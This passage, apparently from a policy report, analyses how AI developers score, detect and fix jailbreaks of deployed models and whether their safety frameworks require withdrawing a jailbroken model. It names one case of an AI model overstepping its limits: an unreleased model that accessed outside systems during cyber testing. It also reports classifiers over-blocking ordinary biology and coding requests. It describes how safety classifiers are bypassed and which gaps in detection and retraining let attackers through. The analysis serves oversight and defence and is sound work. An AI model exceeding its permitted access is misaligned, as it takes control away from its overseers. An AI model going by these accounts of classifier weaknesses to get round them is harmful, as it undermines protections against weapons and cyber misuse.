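That result is sensible for Log4Shell, but it could mislead a grader about the jailbreak. Researchers often demonstrate a technique on an old flaw because that is safe. A model that can find a known flaw on request might also find unknown ones, so the demonstration may understate what the jailbreak can do. A fair grader would have to test the jailbreak on harder targets before settling on zero.

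The discoverability axis has a similar weakness. A trusted reporter who keeps quiet can bring the score down to zero, even though a criminal group could still find the technique independently. No axis covers detection either. Whether Anthropic would have noticed someone using the jailbreak is central to its case for releasing Fable 5, but doesn't affect the basic score. The draft's closest provision is the discretion to raise the level when a fix will take a long time. A government that knew only that a jailbreak was CJS-3 could not tell which premise of the safety case had failed.

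### The safety margin

Some bypasses get past a classifier without producing anything dangerous, because Anthropic deliberately makes its classifiers block more than they need to.

Anthropic sorts cyber requests into four categories. Prohibited uses, such as writing ransomware or sabotaging a power supply, help attackers much more than they help defenders. High-risk dual uses, such as developing exploits or breaking into a system to test it, are part of ordinary security work, but attackers can do serious damage with them. Fable 5's classifiers aim to block both of these categories. Low-risk dual uses include scanning publicly accessible systems and finding flaws that other tools already find. Benign uses include debugging, installing patches and analysing malware.

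Classifiers make mistakes near any boundary, so if Anthropic set the boundary exactly where the danger begins, some dangerous requests would get through. It therefore sets the boundary further out, and a request has to look very clearly safe to pass. The area between the point where danger begins and this stricter boundary is the safety margin. It contains many low-risk requests and some benign ones, all of which Anthropic would prefer to allow. Someone who gets one of these requests past the classifier has bypassed a safeguard, but Anthropic never considered the answer dangerous.

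This was a large part of the argument over the bypass that led to the June suspension. On his blog, Willison (2026) quoted a critic who said the prompts "worked because they were defensive requests" and that removing the ability would make the model worse at fixing bugs.

Developers can also be too quick to dismiss a bypass as falling within the margin. A trick that makes a harmless request look safe enough to pass might do the same for a harmful one. To show that a bypass stayed within the margin, a developer has to try the same technique on requests from the prohibited and high-risk categories and find that it fails. If it succeeds there too, the harmless answer was an early sign of a more serious bypass.

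### A baseline that moves with rivals

CJS measures a jailbreak against the tools attackers already have. A jailbreak of Fable 5 can therefore score lower if another developer's model has weak safeguards, because attackers can get more help from that model and the jailbreak adds less.

The same comparison affects what the classifiers block. Anthropic classes finding a flaw as high-risk if other widely available models can't easily find it, and as low-risk if they can. As rival models improve, requests move from high-risk to low-risk even though they could do just as much damage as before.

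Scoring a jailbreak by comparing it with other available tools could become circular. Suppose two companies sell equally capable models and a single new technique jailbreaks both on the same day. Each company could cite the other's model as an available tool and score its own jailbreak at zero, even though attackers gained something they did not have the day before. Graders could avoid this by counting only the tools that were available before the technique appeared, but Anthropic's draft does not spell out such a rule.

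0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation* scores a technique from 0 to 10, with up to 4 points for the share of vendors and models it works on. The rest depend on how flexible the technique is across subjects and how dangerous its outputs are. Working on every model on the market therefore raises a technique's score, whereas on Anthropic's scale it can lower the score. The difference arises because 0DIN measures how big a problem the technique is for the industry, while CJS measures how much one company's failure adds to the danger.

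Anthropic's question is the right one for deciding whether a withdrawal would help. Taking a model offline does little good if attackers can quickly switch to an equally useful one, and it deprives defenders of a tool for finding and fixing flaws. But to decide whether its original permission for the release still stands, a developer should use the same baseline as when it granted that permission. For Opus 4, that baseline was the tools available in 2023. If the developer switches to today's tools once a jailbreak appears, the permission can still look justified while the risk it was meant to limit keeps growing.

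Defenders of a relative scale reply, with good evidence, that every model would fail an absolute one. By the end of 2025, AISI had found a way past the safeguards of every system it had tested, and the newest models still fail some of the time. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests by a security company, lists a 1.4% chance that a single attempt to get help with chemical weapons will succeed against OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. For Google's Gemini 4 Neon, the chance is 5.7% for chemical weapons and 6.2% for biological weapons. If attempts were independent, someone who made 100 of them against GPT-6.2 Astra would have about a three in four chance of succeeding at least once.

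This is a good reply to anyone who demands that no jailbreak exist, but it doesn't work against a fixed baseline, which allows failures and requires only that the amount of danger they add not depend on what rivals are doing. It also assumes that a standard nobody can meet must be wrong. If every model failed a reasonable test of whether it adds to the risk of catastrophe, that could equally be a reason to hold back the most dangerous abilities.

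### Who grades, and what the grade leads to

The draft does not require anyone independent to check the developer's grade. Adam Gleave, who leads FAR.AI, has tested models for many of the leading companies before release. He writes in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that the companies listen to outside findings but dispute their severity, set their own timetables for updating safeguards and do not guarantee that they will act.

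The rule against lowering a score gives some protection, but only after the developer has chosen the numbers that go into it. The most important number is the capability gain, because a zero there ends the grading. It is also the hardest for an outsider to check, since that requires knowing what the model can do without its safeguards. The companies helping to write the scale also have a stake in the outcome. They include Amazon, Microsoft and Google (Quartz, 2026), which all offer Fable 5 through their cloud services, as Anthropic noted when it restored access. Still, published criteria are better than a company simply declaring that a jailbreak was minor, because a critic can now say which axis the company scored wrongly.

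No CJS level, not even CJS-4, requires a developer to withdraw a model or take any other action. Anthropic was still calling the scale an early draft in late November 2026. By then the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, had proposed another rating, modelled on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, the standard scale for software flaws (Ferreira, 2026, *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*). It grades jailbreaks by capability gain, scope and ease of deployment, which closely resemble three of Anthropic's axes. The software scale is a reasonable model for describing severity, but it leaves the response to whoever uses the software. An AI developer that adopted the same arrangement would need a separate rule for when to withdraw a model.

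### Biological jailbreaks

There appears to be no public scale like CJS for biology, even though biological weapons were the main reason for Anthropic's classifiers. The nearest equivalent is Anthropic's bounty for jailbreaks related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In 2025 it paid between $1,500 and $26,000, with more for jailbreaks that were more universal and degraded the model's answers less. These criteria roughly match breadth and capability gain. However, the payment is a private judgement between Anthropic and the finder, and doesn't give governments a common scale for deciding how worried to be about a jailbreak.

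A biological scale would be harder to build. Checking whether a scanner detects Log4Shell is easy, but finding out whether a jailbreak gives a novice a real advantage in biology may take an experiment like Anthropic's 24-person trial, which needs days of work and expert graders. If developers published worked examples, as Anthropic did for cyber, readers could also learn which kinds of biological help are the most dangerous. Anthropic already keeps the details of its biological threat models internal, so developers and the governments they report to might have to keep any such scale private.

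## Can a quick fix take the place of withdrawal?

A developer that learns of a serious jailbreak has many options short of withdrawal, which means ending all users' access to the model, temporarily or permanently. In its 2025 safeguards report, Anthropic said its choice would depend on how widely known the jailbreak was, how much it unlocked, what resources each remedy needed, and how much each remedy would disrupt legitimate users.

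### From bans to rollback

The mildest response is to ban the accounts that used the jailbreak, which stops the people the developer has caught without affecting other users. In its September 2026 threat intelligence report, Anthropic (2026) uses internal designators for the groups it has seen abusing AI, which should help it track them. But the jailbreak still works for everyone else, and a banned user can come back with a new account or somebody else's. According to Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, some recent misuse involved credentials stolen from business customers.

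Retraining a classifier blocks the technique for all users. It takes engineers a few days and usually produces some extra false positives.

If retraining isn't enough, the developer can widen what the classifier blocks, up to a whole subject. This also stops bypass techniques that nobody has reported yet, as long as the classifier can still recognise the subject. However, it blocks legitimate questions too, as happened with biology questions when Fable 5 launched. Waiting for a more precise biology filter would have delayed the general release by weeks or months, according to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026).

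Fallback makes a wide filter less disruptive, because the system sends each blocked request to a less capable model and the user still gets an answer. Fallback can also remove nearly all of the stronger model's advantage in a dangerous subject. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1, the successor released in September, reports that the model performed almost identically to the older Opus 4.8 on cyber tasks, because the classifiers consistently sent those tasks to Opus 4.8. However, a jailbreak that fools the classifier never triggers the fallback.

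Some bypasses depend on a particular feature, which the developer can switch off. In 2025 Anthropic named fine-tuning, in which customers train a version of the model on their own data, as a form of access that may make safeguards harder to enforce. Switching off fine-tuning would stop every bypass that needs it, but not bypasses through ordinary chat. It would also disrupt products that customers had built on it.

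A stronger measure is to limit the model to vetted users. Anthropic already does this with Mythos 5.1, which is the same model as Fable 5.1 with looser safeguards. Restricting a public model would shut out most attackers, but also most customers. The remaining danger would come from approved users with bad intentions and from people using stolen accounts.

Rollback replaces the model with an earlier or weaker version for everyone. It works even if no classifier recognises the attack, because the service no longer offers the stronger model's abilities. People can keep working, but they lose all of the newer model's improvements, including those unrelated to the danger. Few of Fable 5's early sessions triggered a safeguard, so a rollback would mostly have affected people using the model for something harmless.

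### How rapid response works

Developers prefer to retrain the classifier because almost nobody notices when it goes well. Anthropic calls this rapid response. Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) proposed it in *Rapid Response* as an alternative to building a defence that never fails. Attackers had publicly broken even strong new defences within hours of their release, so the researchers suggested watching for new jailbreaks and blocking whole classes of them after seeing a few examples of each.

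The process begins when the developer learns of a jailbreak from its own monitoring or an outside report. Staff confirm that it works and judge how serious it is. A language model then writes many variants of the jailbreak, aimed at other harmful requests. Engineers retrain the classifier on these variants, adding harmless conversations so that it doesn't start blocking everything. They test the new version on attacks it has not seen and on ordinary requests, then ship it to every product that offers the model.

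Peng and colleagues tested this with six known types of attack on three models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o. They gave each defence as few as one successful example of each type and generated 1,000 variants per type. The best method, retraining the classifier that screens users' requests, cut the success rate of new attacks of the same types by a factor of more than 240, and that of modified versions of those attacks by a factor of more than 15. Refusals of harmless requests rose only slightly.

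Much of the improvement came from the variants. When the researchers retrained the classifier on the original examples alone, about 12% of attacks still succeeded on average, compared with about 1.3% when they used the full set of variants.

Anthropic later tried the method on about 16,000 prompts that human red-teamers had written against its early classifiers. It split the prompts by date, retrained a classifier on variants of the earlier half, and tested it on the later half. The attack success rate fell from 11% to 0.53%. The false positive rate on a set of advanced biology questions rose from 17.9% to 21.5%, but Anthropic thought it could probably reduce this by adding more harmless biology to the training data.

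These are good results, but the people who wrote the later prompts were not attacking the retrained classifier. After a real fix, attackers change their prompts when the old ones stop working. The modified attacks in the 2024 experiment are closer to this, and the protection against them was much weaker. AISI's testing of GPT-5.6 was closer still, and AISI found new universal jailbreaks after OpenAI had fixed the earlier ones.

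Building Anthropic's new classifier took 30 to 40 minutes, and evaluating it took another one to two hours. Deploying it could add days. Anthropic said it could often complete a rapid response in one to ten days, so most of that time must be spent on something other than training. To fix jailbreaks faster, a developer would gain more from clear procedures for confirming a report and releasing an update than from faster training.

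More recent work tries to automate or avoid retraining. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (2026) follows a small classifier in commercial use through six rounds of updates. AI agents write the new training examples, check them, retrain the classifier and decide what to do next. *Regime-Conditional Verification* (Sandoval and Topcu, 2026) describes a lightweight add-on that estimates when a classifier is probably wrong and corrects it without retraining. At best, it caught 81% of the unsafe content the classifier had missed. That is too low to replace a proper fix for a weapons jailbreak, but it could reduce the risk while engineers prepare one.

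### Finding the jailbreak in the first place

Some people report jailbreaks to Anthropic so it can fix them. Government testers from Britain and the United States built an automated system that produced an effective universal jailbreak, and Anthropic used the result to improve its safeguards. When Fable 5 returned in July, the company opened another reporting programme for cyber jailbreaks. It also said it was creating a team to monitor the main reporting channels around the clock, and would start deploying preliminary mitigations as soon as it confirmed a jailbreak of the most severe class.

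Monitoring reports around the clock lets a developer respond to them sooner, but it does not help with a jailbreak that nobody reports. To find an unreported jailbreak, the developer has to look at how people are using the model, and a single conversation may not be enough. Anthropic argues that the most sophisticated misuse can involve many tasks spread over several sessions and accounts. A system that checks each exchange and immediately deletes it cannot connect those tasks.

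This is why Anthropic began keeping Fable 5 traffic for 30 days. Once a developer knows what a jailbreak looks like, it can also search stored data for earlier uses and find out whether anyone obtained something dangerous, as Anthropic did after Pliny's claim in June. But if the developer learns of a jailbreak two months after its first use, it will almost always have deleted the earliest conversations.

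Many businesses objected to the policy, especially in regulated industries such as banking and healthcare. Within three months Anthropic had relaxed it, though by less than the headline of CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* suggests. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Covered Models* still listed 30-day retention as the default for its most capable models, including the new Fable 5.2. Eligible customers can temporarily use the Fable models with no retention in their own internal applications. The classifiers still check that traffic in real time, and Anthropic may end the arrangement if it leads to misuse.

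The planned replacement, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, lets a customer keep the logs in cloud storage it controls. Anthropic's automated systems search a rolling window of traffic for signs of serious misuse and send any warnings to the customer, whose staff review them. This works well for stolen credentials, since the customer wants to catch the thief. It may work less well for a new jailbreak that threatens everyone who uses the model, because how soon Anthropic understands the technique could depend on the customer's security team.

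OpenAI is working with early customers to test a system that looks for patterns of misuse across related interactions and sends OpenAI only a narrow safety signal, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026). If it works, developers will have a weaker case for holding customers' data themselves. Without that data, though, they presumably couldn't search old conversations for a technique they learned about later.

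### Detection time and exposure

A calculation with hypothetical numbers shows why detection matters so much. Suppose that attackers find four serious jailbreaks a year, that the developer takes five days to detect each one and two more to fix it, and that the jailbreaks never overlap. The model is then exposed for 4 × (5 + 2) = 28 days a year.

If the developer withdraws the model whenever it detects a serious jailbreak and restores it once the fix is ready, it avoids the two days of exposure during each repair, or 8 days a year. The other 20 days remain, because the developer cannot respond to a jailbreak it doesn't know about. Halving the detection time would remove 10 days without taking the model offline.

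| Illustrative case | Days exposed with a quick fix only | Days exposed with withdrawal on detection | Days removed by withdrawal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four jailbreaks, 5 days to detect and 2 to fix | 28 | 20 | 8 |
| The same, but 2.5 days to detect | 18 | 10 | 8 |
| The first case, but one jailbreak takes 100 days to detect | 123 | 115 | 8 |
| The first case, but one jailbreak takes 60 days to fix | 86 | 20 | 66 |

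When fixes are quick, detection time therefore matters more than willingness to withdraw the model. The last row shows the exception, where a repair takes much longer than detection. Most of the exposure then comes after the developer knows about the problem, and withdrawal would prevent nearly all of it.

The 28 days are fewer than Anthropic was prepared to accept in 2025. It forecast one day in every five to ten, or less often, which allows for roughly 36 to 73 days a year. The forecast did not include jailbreaks that attackers kept secret.

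Counting days also treats every day as equally dangerous, which is often wrong. If the developer learns of a jailbreak because someone posted it online, many more people may try it in the two days after detection than in the five days before. Withdrawing the model would then prevent much more than 8/28 of the misuse. The kind of harm matters too, because a cyberattack may take only one of the 28 days.

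Instead of withdrawing the model during the two days of repair, a developer could also temporarily block the whole subject or limit it to vetted users, and keep the model running for everything else. This would provide part of the benefit of withdrawal with much less disruption, as long as the jailbreak does not also hide the subject from the classifier.

### When a quick fix is not enough

Peng and colleagues wrote that for rapid response to prevent serious misuse, the developer has to find jailbreaks before malicious users exploit them and has to respond quickly. Each failure also has to do little damage. If a single answer can directly cause great harm, they wrote, relying only on rapid response may be inadequate.

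Anthropic did not detect the missing filters on its contractor chats for eleven months. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the disclosure led the company to revise its assessment of chemical and biological risk. The gap affected only contractors, so it was less dangerous than a public jailbreak of the same length. Even so, Anthropic had written in the safeguards report that time without working output classifiers was somewhat like having a universal jailbreak available, but worse, and had expected it to be rare.

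No attacker caused that gap, and retraining would not have closed it. *Constitutional Classifiers++* reports that Anthropic had already found, during development and red-teaming, that infrastructure bugs could act as jailbreaks. Even a perfect classifier gives no protection if an error stops it from running. A developer therefore has to test the whole system regularly in every product, as well as watch for clever prompts.

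A jailbreak may return in another form even if the developer finds it promptly. Anthropic's new classifier in June blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases, but that figure covers only that technique. Anthropic is optimistic that the protection from fixes accumulates, because it has found that training against one category of jailbreak can protect against entirely different ones. But Peng and colleagues warned that attackers who know how a developer retrains its classifiers might design attacks to exploit the retraining. The best way to test a fix is to have people who know about it attack the model again.

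Some flaws have no quick fix. Anthropic's second tier of response, for attacks that reveal a fundamental weakness, involves new defences or changes to the system's design and takes weeks to months. This case is the last row of the table, where withdrawal would make the most difference. In the safeguards report, Anthropic says only that it would "consider costly remediations" if jailbreaks became much more common than it expected. The examples it gives, as possibilities and not commitments, include stronger classifiers, larger bounties and better infrastructure, but not rollback or withdrawal. The company's later severity scale does not require rollback or withdrawal either.

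### Pressure to loosen the filters

Patching tends to make filters stricter, while users press for looser ones. A day after Fable 5 launched, Goldman (2026) reported in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that Anthropic had retreated from hidden limits on the model after AI researchers and developers accused the company of "secret sabotage". The classifier that Anthropic added in June to end the suspension then blocked harmless coding requests more often.

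Biology users had the most to complain about. The Next Web's *'Access versus catastrophe': Anthropic reopens biology on its top model* describes the excessive blocking as a running joke and reports that some sessions stopped mid-task. On 7 August 2026, Anthropic updated the biology classifier, which reduced biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in the company's own tests. Fable 5 could then help people with everyday questions, such as how to interpret a laboratory result, and give clinicians more help with their work.

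Anthropic did this by rewriting the classifier's constitution to describe harmless uses in more detail, with comments from a range of experts, and then retraining the classifier. Requests to Fable 5 about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to a weaker model, which by then was Opus 5. This left Fable 5 unsuitable for professional biology research and drug development, for which Anthropic plans to give vetted researchers separate access.

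A classifier can block less without becoming weaker if, for example, it gets better at telling medical questions from weapons questions. Anthropic said it had verified that the new version still generally caught harmful and dual-use research. But the update also reduced the safety margin, so a minor jailbreak that the margin would once have contained may now get further. Anthropic published how much fallbacks had fallen but gave no matching figure for jailbreak resistance, so outsiders could not tell whether security had suffered.

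Anthropic then loosened the cyber filters in September with Fable 5.1. It now lets anyone use the model to find vulnerabilities in source code. It still blocks the same search in compiled programs, because attackers often lack the source code and defenders usually have it. The June bypass had got Fable 5 to find vulnerabilities. Anthropic allowed much of this kind of work less than three months after a government treated that bypass as grounds for restricting Fable 5.

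Fable 5.1 also blocked far fewer defensive coding tasks than Fable 5, though more than Opus 5. Anthropic gave it a wider safety margin than Opus 5 because Fable 5.1 is better at cyberattacks.

Anthropic published much more about security this time. The classifiers caught essentially all the harmful examples in Anthropic's coverage test. Fable 5.1 was about as robust as Fable 5 against an automated attacker that could call the model up to 400 times per attempt. Trajectory Labs, an outside firm, attacked Fable 5.1 for roughly 74 hours. It found no universal jailbreak and got no complete working exploit from the model alone. Another outside firm, 10a Labs, sent over 6,700 prompts without obtaining anything it could turn into a weapon. Anthropic found no evidence of a jailbreak at the critical level.

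Seventy-four hours of testing is short compared with the more than 1,000 hours in the bounty before Fable 5, but the several kinds of tests together are reasonable evidence that the cyber filters became more precise without becoming much easier to break.

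## Do AI companies' safety frameworks require withdrawal?

For sixteen months, Anthropic's safety framework required the company to take a model offline if it could find no other way to make the safeguards adequate. Anthropic removed that rule in February 2026. OpenAI and most other large developers set conditions for releasing a dangerous model but don't specify what they must do if its safeguards fail later.

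### Anthropic's first policy

The 2023 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy covered dangerous abilities that the company's tests had missed, a problem researchers call under-elicitation. If Anthropic discovered such an ability in a released model, it promised to stop deploying the model to new customers and check whether existing uses posed a safety emergency. In an emergency, it would quickly add the minimum safeguards needed to keep serving existing customers. Anthropic expected that it would seldom have to withdraw the model from them, because it tested for abilities some way below the dangerous level.

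That promise covered mistakes about what a model could do, not bypassed safeguards. Closing the model to new customers, the promised remedy, would also have worked badly against a jailbreak, because existing customers with a working technique could have kept using it.

A separate promise covered jailbreaks of models that needed ASL-3 protections. Anthropic would promptly patch or mitigate any weakness it learned of that could enable a catastrophe. As an example of "promptly", the policy gave half the time it would realistically take someone to cause the harm. If that took a day, Anthropic would have had 12 hours, less than the one to ten days it later gave for a typical rapid response. Anthropic removed the example when it rewrote the policy in October 2024, before it had released any model that needed ASL-3.

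The first policy is better known for a promise about models still in development. GovAI recounts that Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before reaching the next level of capability.

### The "de-deploy" clause

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) was in force when the company released Claude Opus 4. Its rule on withdrawal dated from the October 2024 rewrite, and the policy's changelog records no later amendment to it. Whenever a model needed the ASL-3 safeguards and Anthropic could not implement them immediately, the rule required the company to "act promptly to reduce interim risk to acceptable levels".

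Anthropic could begin with interim measures, which were quicker or simpler than the full standard but gave the same level of assurance. These included blocking responses, downgrading to a less capable model in one subject, and making automated monitoring more sensitive. If several measures were good enough, Anthropic would choose the one that changed customers' experience least. If none were good enough, it promised to "de-deploy the model" and replace it with one below the capability threshold. It could restore the original once it could meet the full standard. This would have combined a withdrawal with a rollback, because customers would have lost the model they were using but still had a weaker one.

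Anthropic seems to have written the de-deploy rule mainly for a model found to need ASL-3 protections before they were ready. The rule applied less obviously to protections that were in place and then failed, but the rest of the policy suggests that it covered them too. To meet the standard, Anthropic had to show that it would repair any breach "promptly enough" to keep the system from meaningfully helping anyone cause a catastrophe. If it could not show this, it had to restrict the model's deployment as the de-deploy rule set out. On this reading, Anthropic had to withdraw a model if it could neither patch nor contain a jailbreak.

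Suppose that in late 2025 someone had found a universal jailbreak for questions about biological weapons, and that fixing it required eight weeks of redesign. Anthropic could have sent all biology questions to a weaker model in the meantime. But if the jailbreak disguised its questions so well that the system no longer recognised them as biology, this measure would have failed, and more sensitive monitoring might have failed for the same reason. If both measures failed, Anthropic would have had to take the model down. It would not have had to do so if engineers could have patched the jailbreak in four days.

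In a passage on emergency planning, Anthropic's policy required the company to develop and rehearse procedures for severe jailbreaks of released models, "including restricting access in safety emergencies that cannot otherwise be mitigated". Anthropic therefore had to be able to restrict access, but the passage did not specify when it must do so.

Under the clause, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decided on interim measures. They had to share their plan with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of outside trustees who could appoint directors. The clause set no deadline in days and required no public announcement. Anthropic expected that it would rarely need stronger measures. Its non-binding plans from October 2024 were even milder. If Anthropic couldn't patch a jailbreak at once, it planned to adjust the model's prompting to reinforce the safety constraints.

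The clause would also have become harder to follow as models improved, because the replacement had to be below the capability threshold. By February 2026, Anthropic could no longer make a strong case that the risk from its newest models was low. Replacing a jailbroken flagship model with its predecessor would not have satisfied the clause if the predecessor also needed ASL-3 protections. Customers might have ended up with a much older or much smaller model.

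The clause also did not cover cyberattacks. Version 2.2 listed cyber operations as an ability that needed investigation, but it set no threshold for them and required no particular safeguards, so a cyber jailbreak could not have triggered de-deployment, no matter how serious it was.

### What version 3 kept

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped the de-deploy rule. Anthropic has revised the policy four times since, most recently in July, and has not added a similar rule. The policy now separates Anthropic's own plans from its recommendations for the industry, which Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following" unilaterally.

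One of Anthropic's own plans in version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) comes close to a trigger for withdrawal. Anthropic promises classifiers "at least as robust as our initial Constitutional Classifiers" for models that could help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons. Outsiders know something about how robust those early classifiers were because the public attacked them in February 2025. If a new jailbreak were far easier to find than those of 2025, a critic could argue that Anthropic had fallen below its own minimum.

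The policy does not specify what would happen next. An employee could report the shortfall as noncompliance. Anthropic would then have to investigate and, if it substantiated the report, take "appropriate and proportional corrective action", which might include withdrawal but doesn't have to. It would also have to notify the board if the problem involved a material safety risk, and it could choose to tell the public. Roughly once a year, an outside reviewer checks whether Anthropic has kept its main procedural commitments, but not whether the results were safe.

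The other main requirement is disclosure, through a Risk Report that Anthropic publishes every three to six months. Each report must describe the safeguards on every publicly deployed model, how effective they are and how much risk remains. It must also cover noteworthy cases in which Anthropic's practices "deviated (including temporarily) or changed" from the previous report, and how those cases affected overall risk.

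This wording fits the contractor chats that ran without biological filters for eleven months, because Anthropic had described safeguards that were not running. It fits a jailbreak less well, because Anthropic may be running a classifier exactly as described when someone bypasses it. In that case, Anthropic's practices have not deviated from its description, and the jailbreak would belong in the discussion of how effective the safeguards are, where Anthropic has more freedom to decide how much to write.

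The public could also wait about seven months to learn of a safeguard failure. A report has to be complete only up to a coverage date, which can be 30 days before publication. If a safeguard failed the day after that date, Anthropic could leave the failure out and describe it in the next report, up to six months after the first one came out. Anthropic has to publish an analysis between reports in some circumstances, but these involve new or more capable models, not weaker safeguards on an existing one. It can disclose a failure sooner, and it commented on the June bypass of Fable 5 within days.

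Between reports, Anthropic can either keep its safeguards as it described them or "track and report noteworthy changes and deviations". It should try hard to ensure that lasting changes do not significantly increase the risk. The policy explicitly distinguishes these from temporary changes, for which it sets no such expectation.

The biggest change is in how Anthropic decides whether a model stays available. Under version 2.2, the decision depended on whether the safeguards met a standard. Now Anthropic must explain in each report whether the benefits of its models justify the remaining risks, and the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision. They can keep a model with weakened safeguards on sale if they conclude that it still does more good than harm. They need approval from the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust only if the argument depends heavily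 on other developers' models already posing similar risks.

The approval requirement matters because the baseline for judging risk can move. Under version 3.4, Anthropic still measures some dangerous abilities against a fixed baseline, such as a world with only the best AI models of 2023. But once a model has passed a threshold, Anthropic can cite its competitors' weaker safeguards as a reason to keep its own model available. It must then explain how the comparison affected its assessment and acknowledge risks that are significant in absolute terms, even if its own contribution is small.

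Anthropic retained a few firm promises to delay a model, but they apply only to models that can automate or dramatically accelerate AI research, and they depend on competitors. For example, if Anthropic has a clear lead with such a model, it will delay deployment until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. For other cases, an April 2026 revision added that Anthropic "would strongly consider pausing development and/or deployment". Anthropic said this only clarified a freedom it already had.

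Version 3.4 of Anthropic's framework still has no capability threshold for cyberattacks. Two of its four thresholds cover chemical and biological weapons, one covers misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, and one covers automated research. The Fable 5 bypass that worried the US government in June involved cyber abilities, so it did not weaken a safeguard that the framework required. Fable 5 went offline because of a government directive, and the framework would have let it stay available.

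Anthropic also publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap, whose goals it describes as public targets and not hard commitments. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, one goal was to build an automated system for finding jailbreaks, which the company completed in October 2026. The goal did not include a rule for what to do with a model when the system finds a serious jailbreak.

### Was Anthropic right to drop the rule?

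Anthropic explained the rewrite as a response to a collective action problem, since overall risk depends on every developer. It argued that if one developer paused to build better safeguards while others did not, those with the weakest protections would set the pace of development, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research and influence policy. Anthropic conceded that this had not happened yet but thought it likely enough to prepare for. It had also found lists of specific controls for future models too rigid, and preferred to ask what argument a developer should be able to make.

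This is a serious argument against pausing development, since a company that stops for a year might never catch up, but it is a much weaker argument against withdrawing a released model for a few weeks. Anthropic could keep training new models and doing safety research while the old one was offline, and customers could use a weaker model in the meantime. The company would lose revenue and perhaps some customers, but it could stay at the frontier. Anthropic could therefore have kept its promise to de-deploy even if it dropped its promise to pause development.

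A better argument for dropping both is that withdrawal achieves little if attackers can switch to a competitor's model. But whether they can depends on the jailbreak and on which other models are available at the time, so the argument supports an exception to the rule. The older policy already had one. Under version 2.2, Anthropic might lower its required safeguards if another developer had passed a threshold without equivalent protections, as long as Anthropic acknowledged the overall risk and pressed the US government to regulate.

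Defenders of the new version can fairly point out that the old clause was weak. It had no deadline and left the decision to the same two executives, and there is no public record of Anthropic using it. Defenders can also say that the new reports give outsiders more information than the old policy did. Anthropic presented the rewrite partly as a way to make its decisions more transparent and accountable.

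Still, even a weak rule puts the burden of explanation on the company. Under version 2.2, if Anthropic left a model online with a jailbreak it could not contain, employees and critics could quote the rule it was breaking. Under version 3.4, they have to argue that Anthropic judged the tradeoffs badly, which is much harder to prove from outside. Anthropic also removed the rule just as its models were becoming dangerous enough for it to matter.

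### OpenAI

The older of OpenAI's two frameworks is the Preparedness Framework, whose second version dates from April 2025. It covers harms on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of senior staff, recommends which safeguards a model needs. OpenAI's leadership accepts or rejects the advice, and a board committee oversees the decision.

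The framework's rules for High and Critical models depend on what a model can do. At the Critical threshold, for example, OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has specified what the safeguards should be. These rules do not cover what OpenAI must do if a safeguard it has already approved stops working. OpenAI also promises not to deploy a High model until the risk is "sufficiently" minimised. "Deploy" more naturally means releasing a model, but the promise could reasonably be read as also forbidding OpenAI from keeping a model deployed once the risk is no longer sufficiently minimised.

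It would also be hard to tell when the promise had been broken. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique published on an online forum, calls the High standard "super vague" and says it is unclear what level of assurance would suffice. This vagueness matters more after release. OpenAI has to convince itself that the safeguards are good enough before it releases a model, but anyone who later wants the model withdrawn has to show that they are not, without a clear standard to measure them against.

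The framework also lets OpenAI lower its requirements if another developer releases a comparably dangerous model without similar safeguards. OpenAI promised to confirm first that the risk had changed, to announce the adjustment publicly, and to keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's. This resembles Anthropic's provision on competitors, except that OpenAI has to announce the change.

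OpenAI wrote its newer document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union. It covers smaller disasters, starting at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident. When OpenAI approves a model, it has to write down why the risk is acceptable and describe "reasonably foreseeable conditions under which the justification may no longer hold".

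A passage in OpenAI's framework requires the company to decide before launch, when nobody yet depends on the model, what would undo the case for releasing it. This is a good idea that Anthropic's current policy lacks. A suitable condition might be "an outside tester finds a universal jailbreak for long cyber tasks in under ten hours". But the passage doesn't require any particular action when one of the conditions occurs. OpenAI also has a plan for safety incidents, under which its staff judge how severe an incident is, act to "mitigate and contain" it and look for the root cause. The framework's description of the plan doesn't mention taking a model offline, and the only deadlines it mentions are the legal ones for reporting incidents to the authorities.

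OpenAI may have changed some of this since. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026), the company was preparing another version of the Preparedness Framework in August 2026. An unreleased model had accessed outside systems during internal cyber testing, and OpenAI paused its largest planned training run of that kind while it strengthened its safeguards. Two weeks later, OpenAI designated Astra as its first model at the Critical threshold. These decisions show that OpenAI will stop work over a model's abilities or a failure to contain it during testing, but they don't show what it would do if customers were already using the model.

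### Other developers

xAI's 2025 framework has the most explicit shutdown clause. If xAI learned of an imminent threat of a seriously harmful event, it listed several steps it might take, such as notifying law enforcement and revoking the accounts involved. If leaving a system running would "materially and unjustifiably" increase the likelihood of a catastrophe, it would temporarily shut the whole system down until it had a more targeted response.

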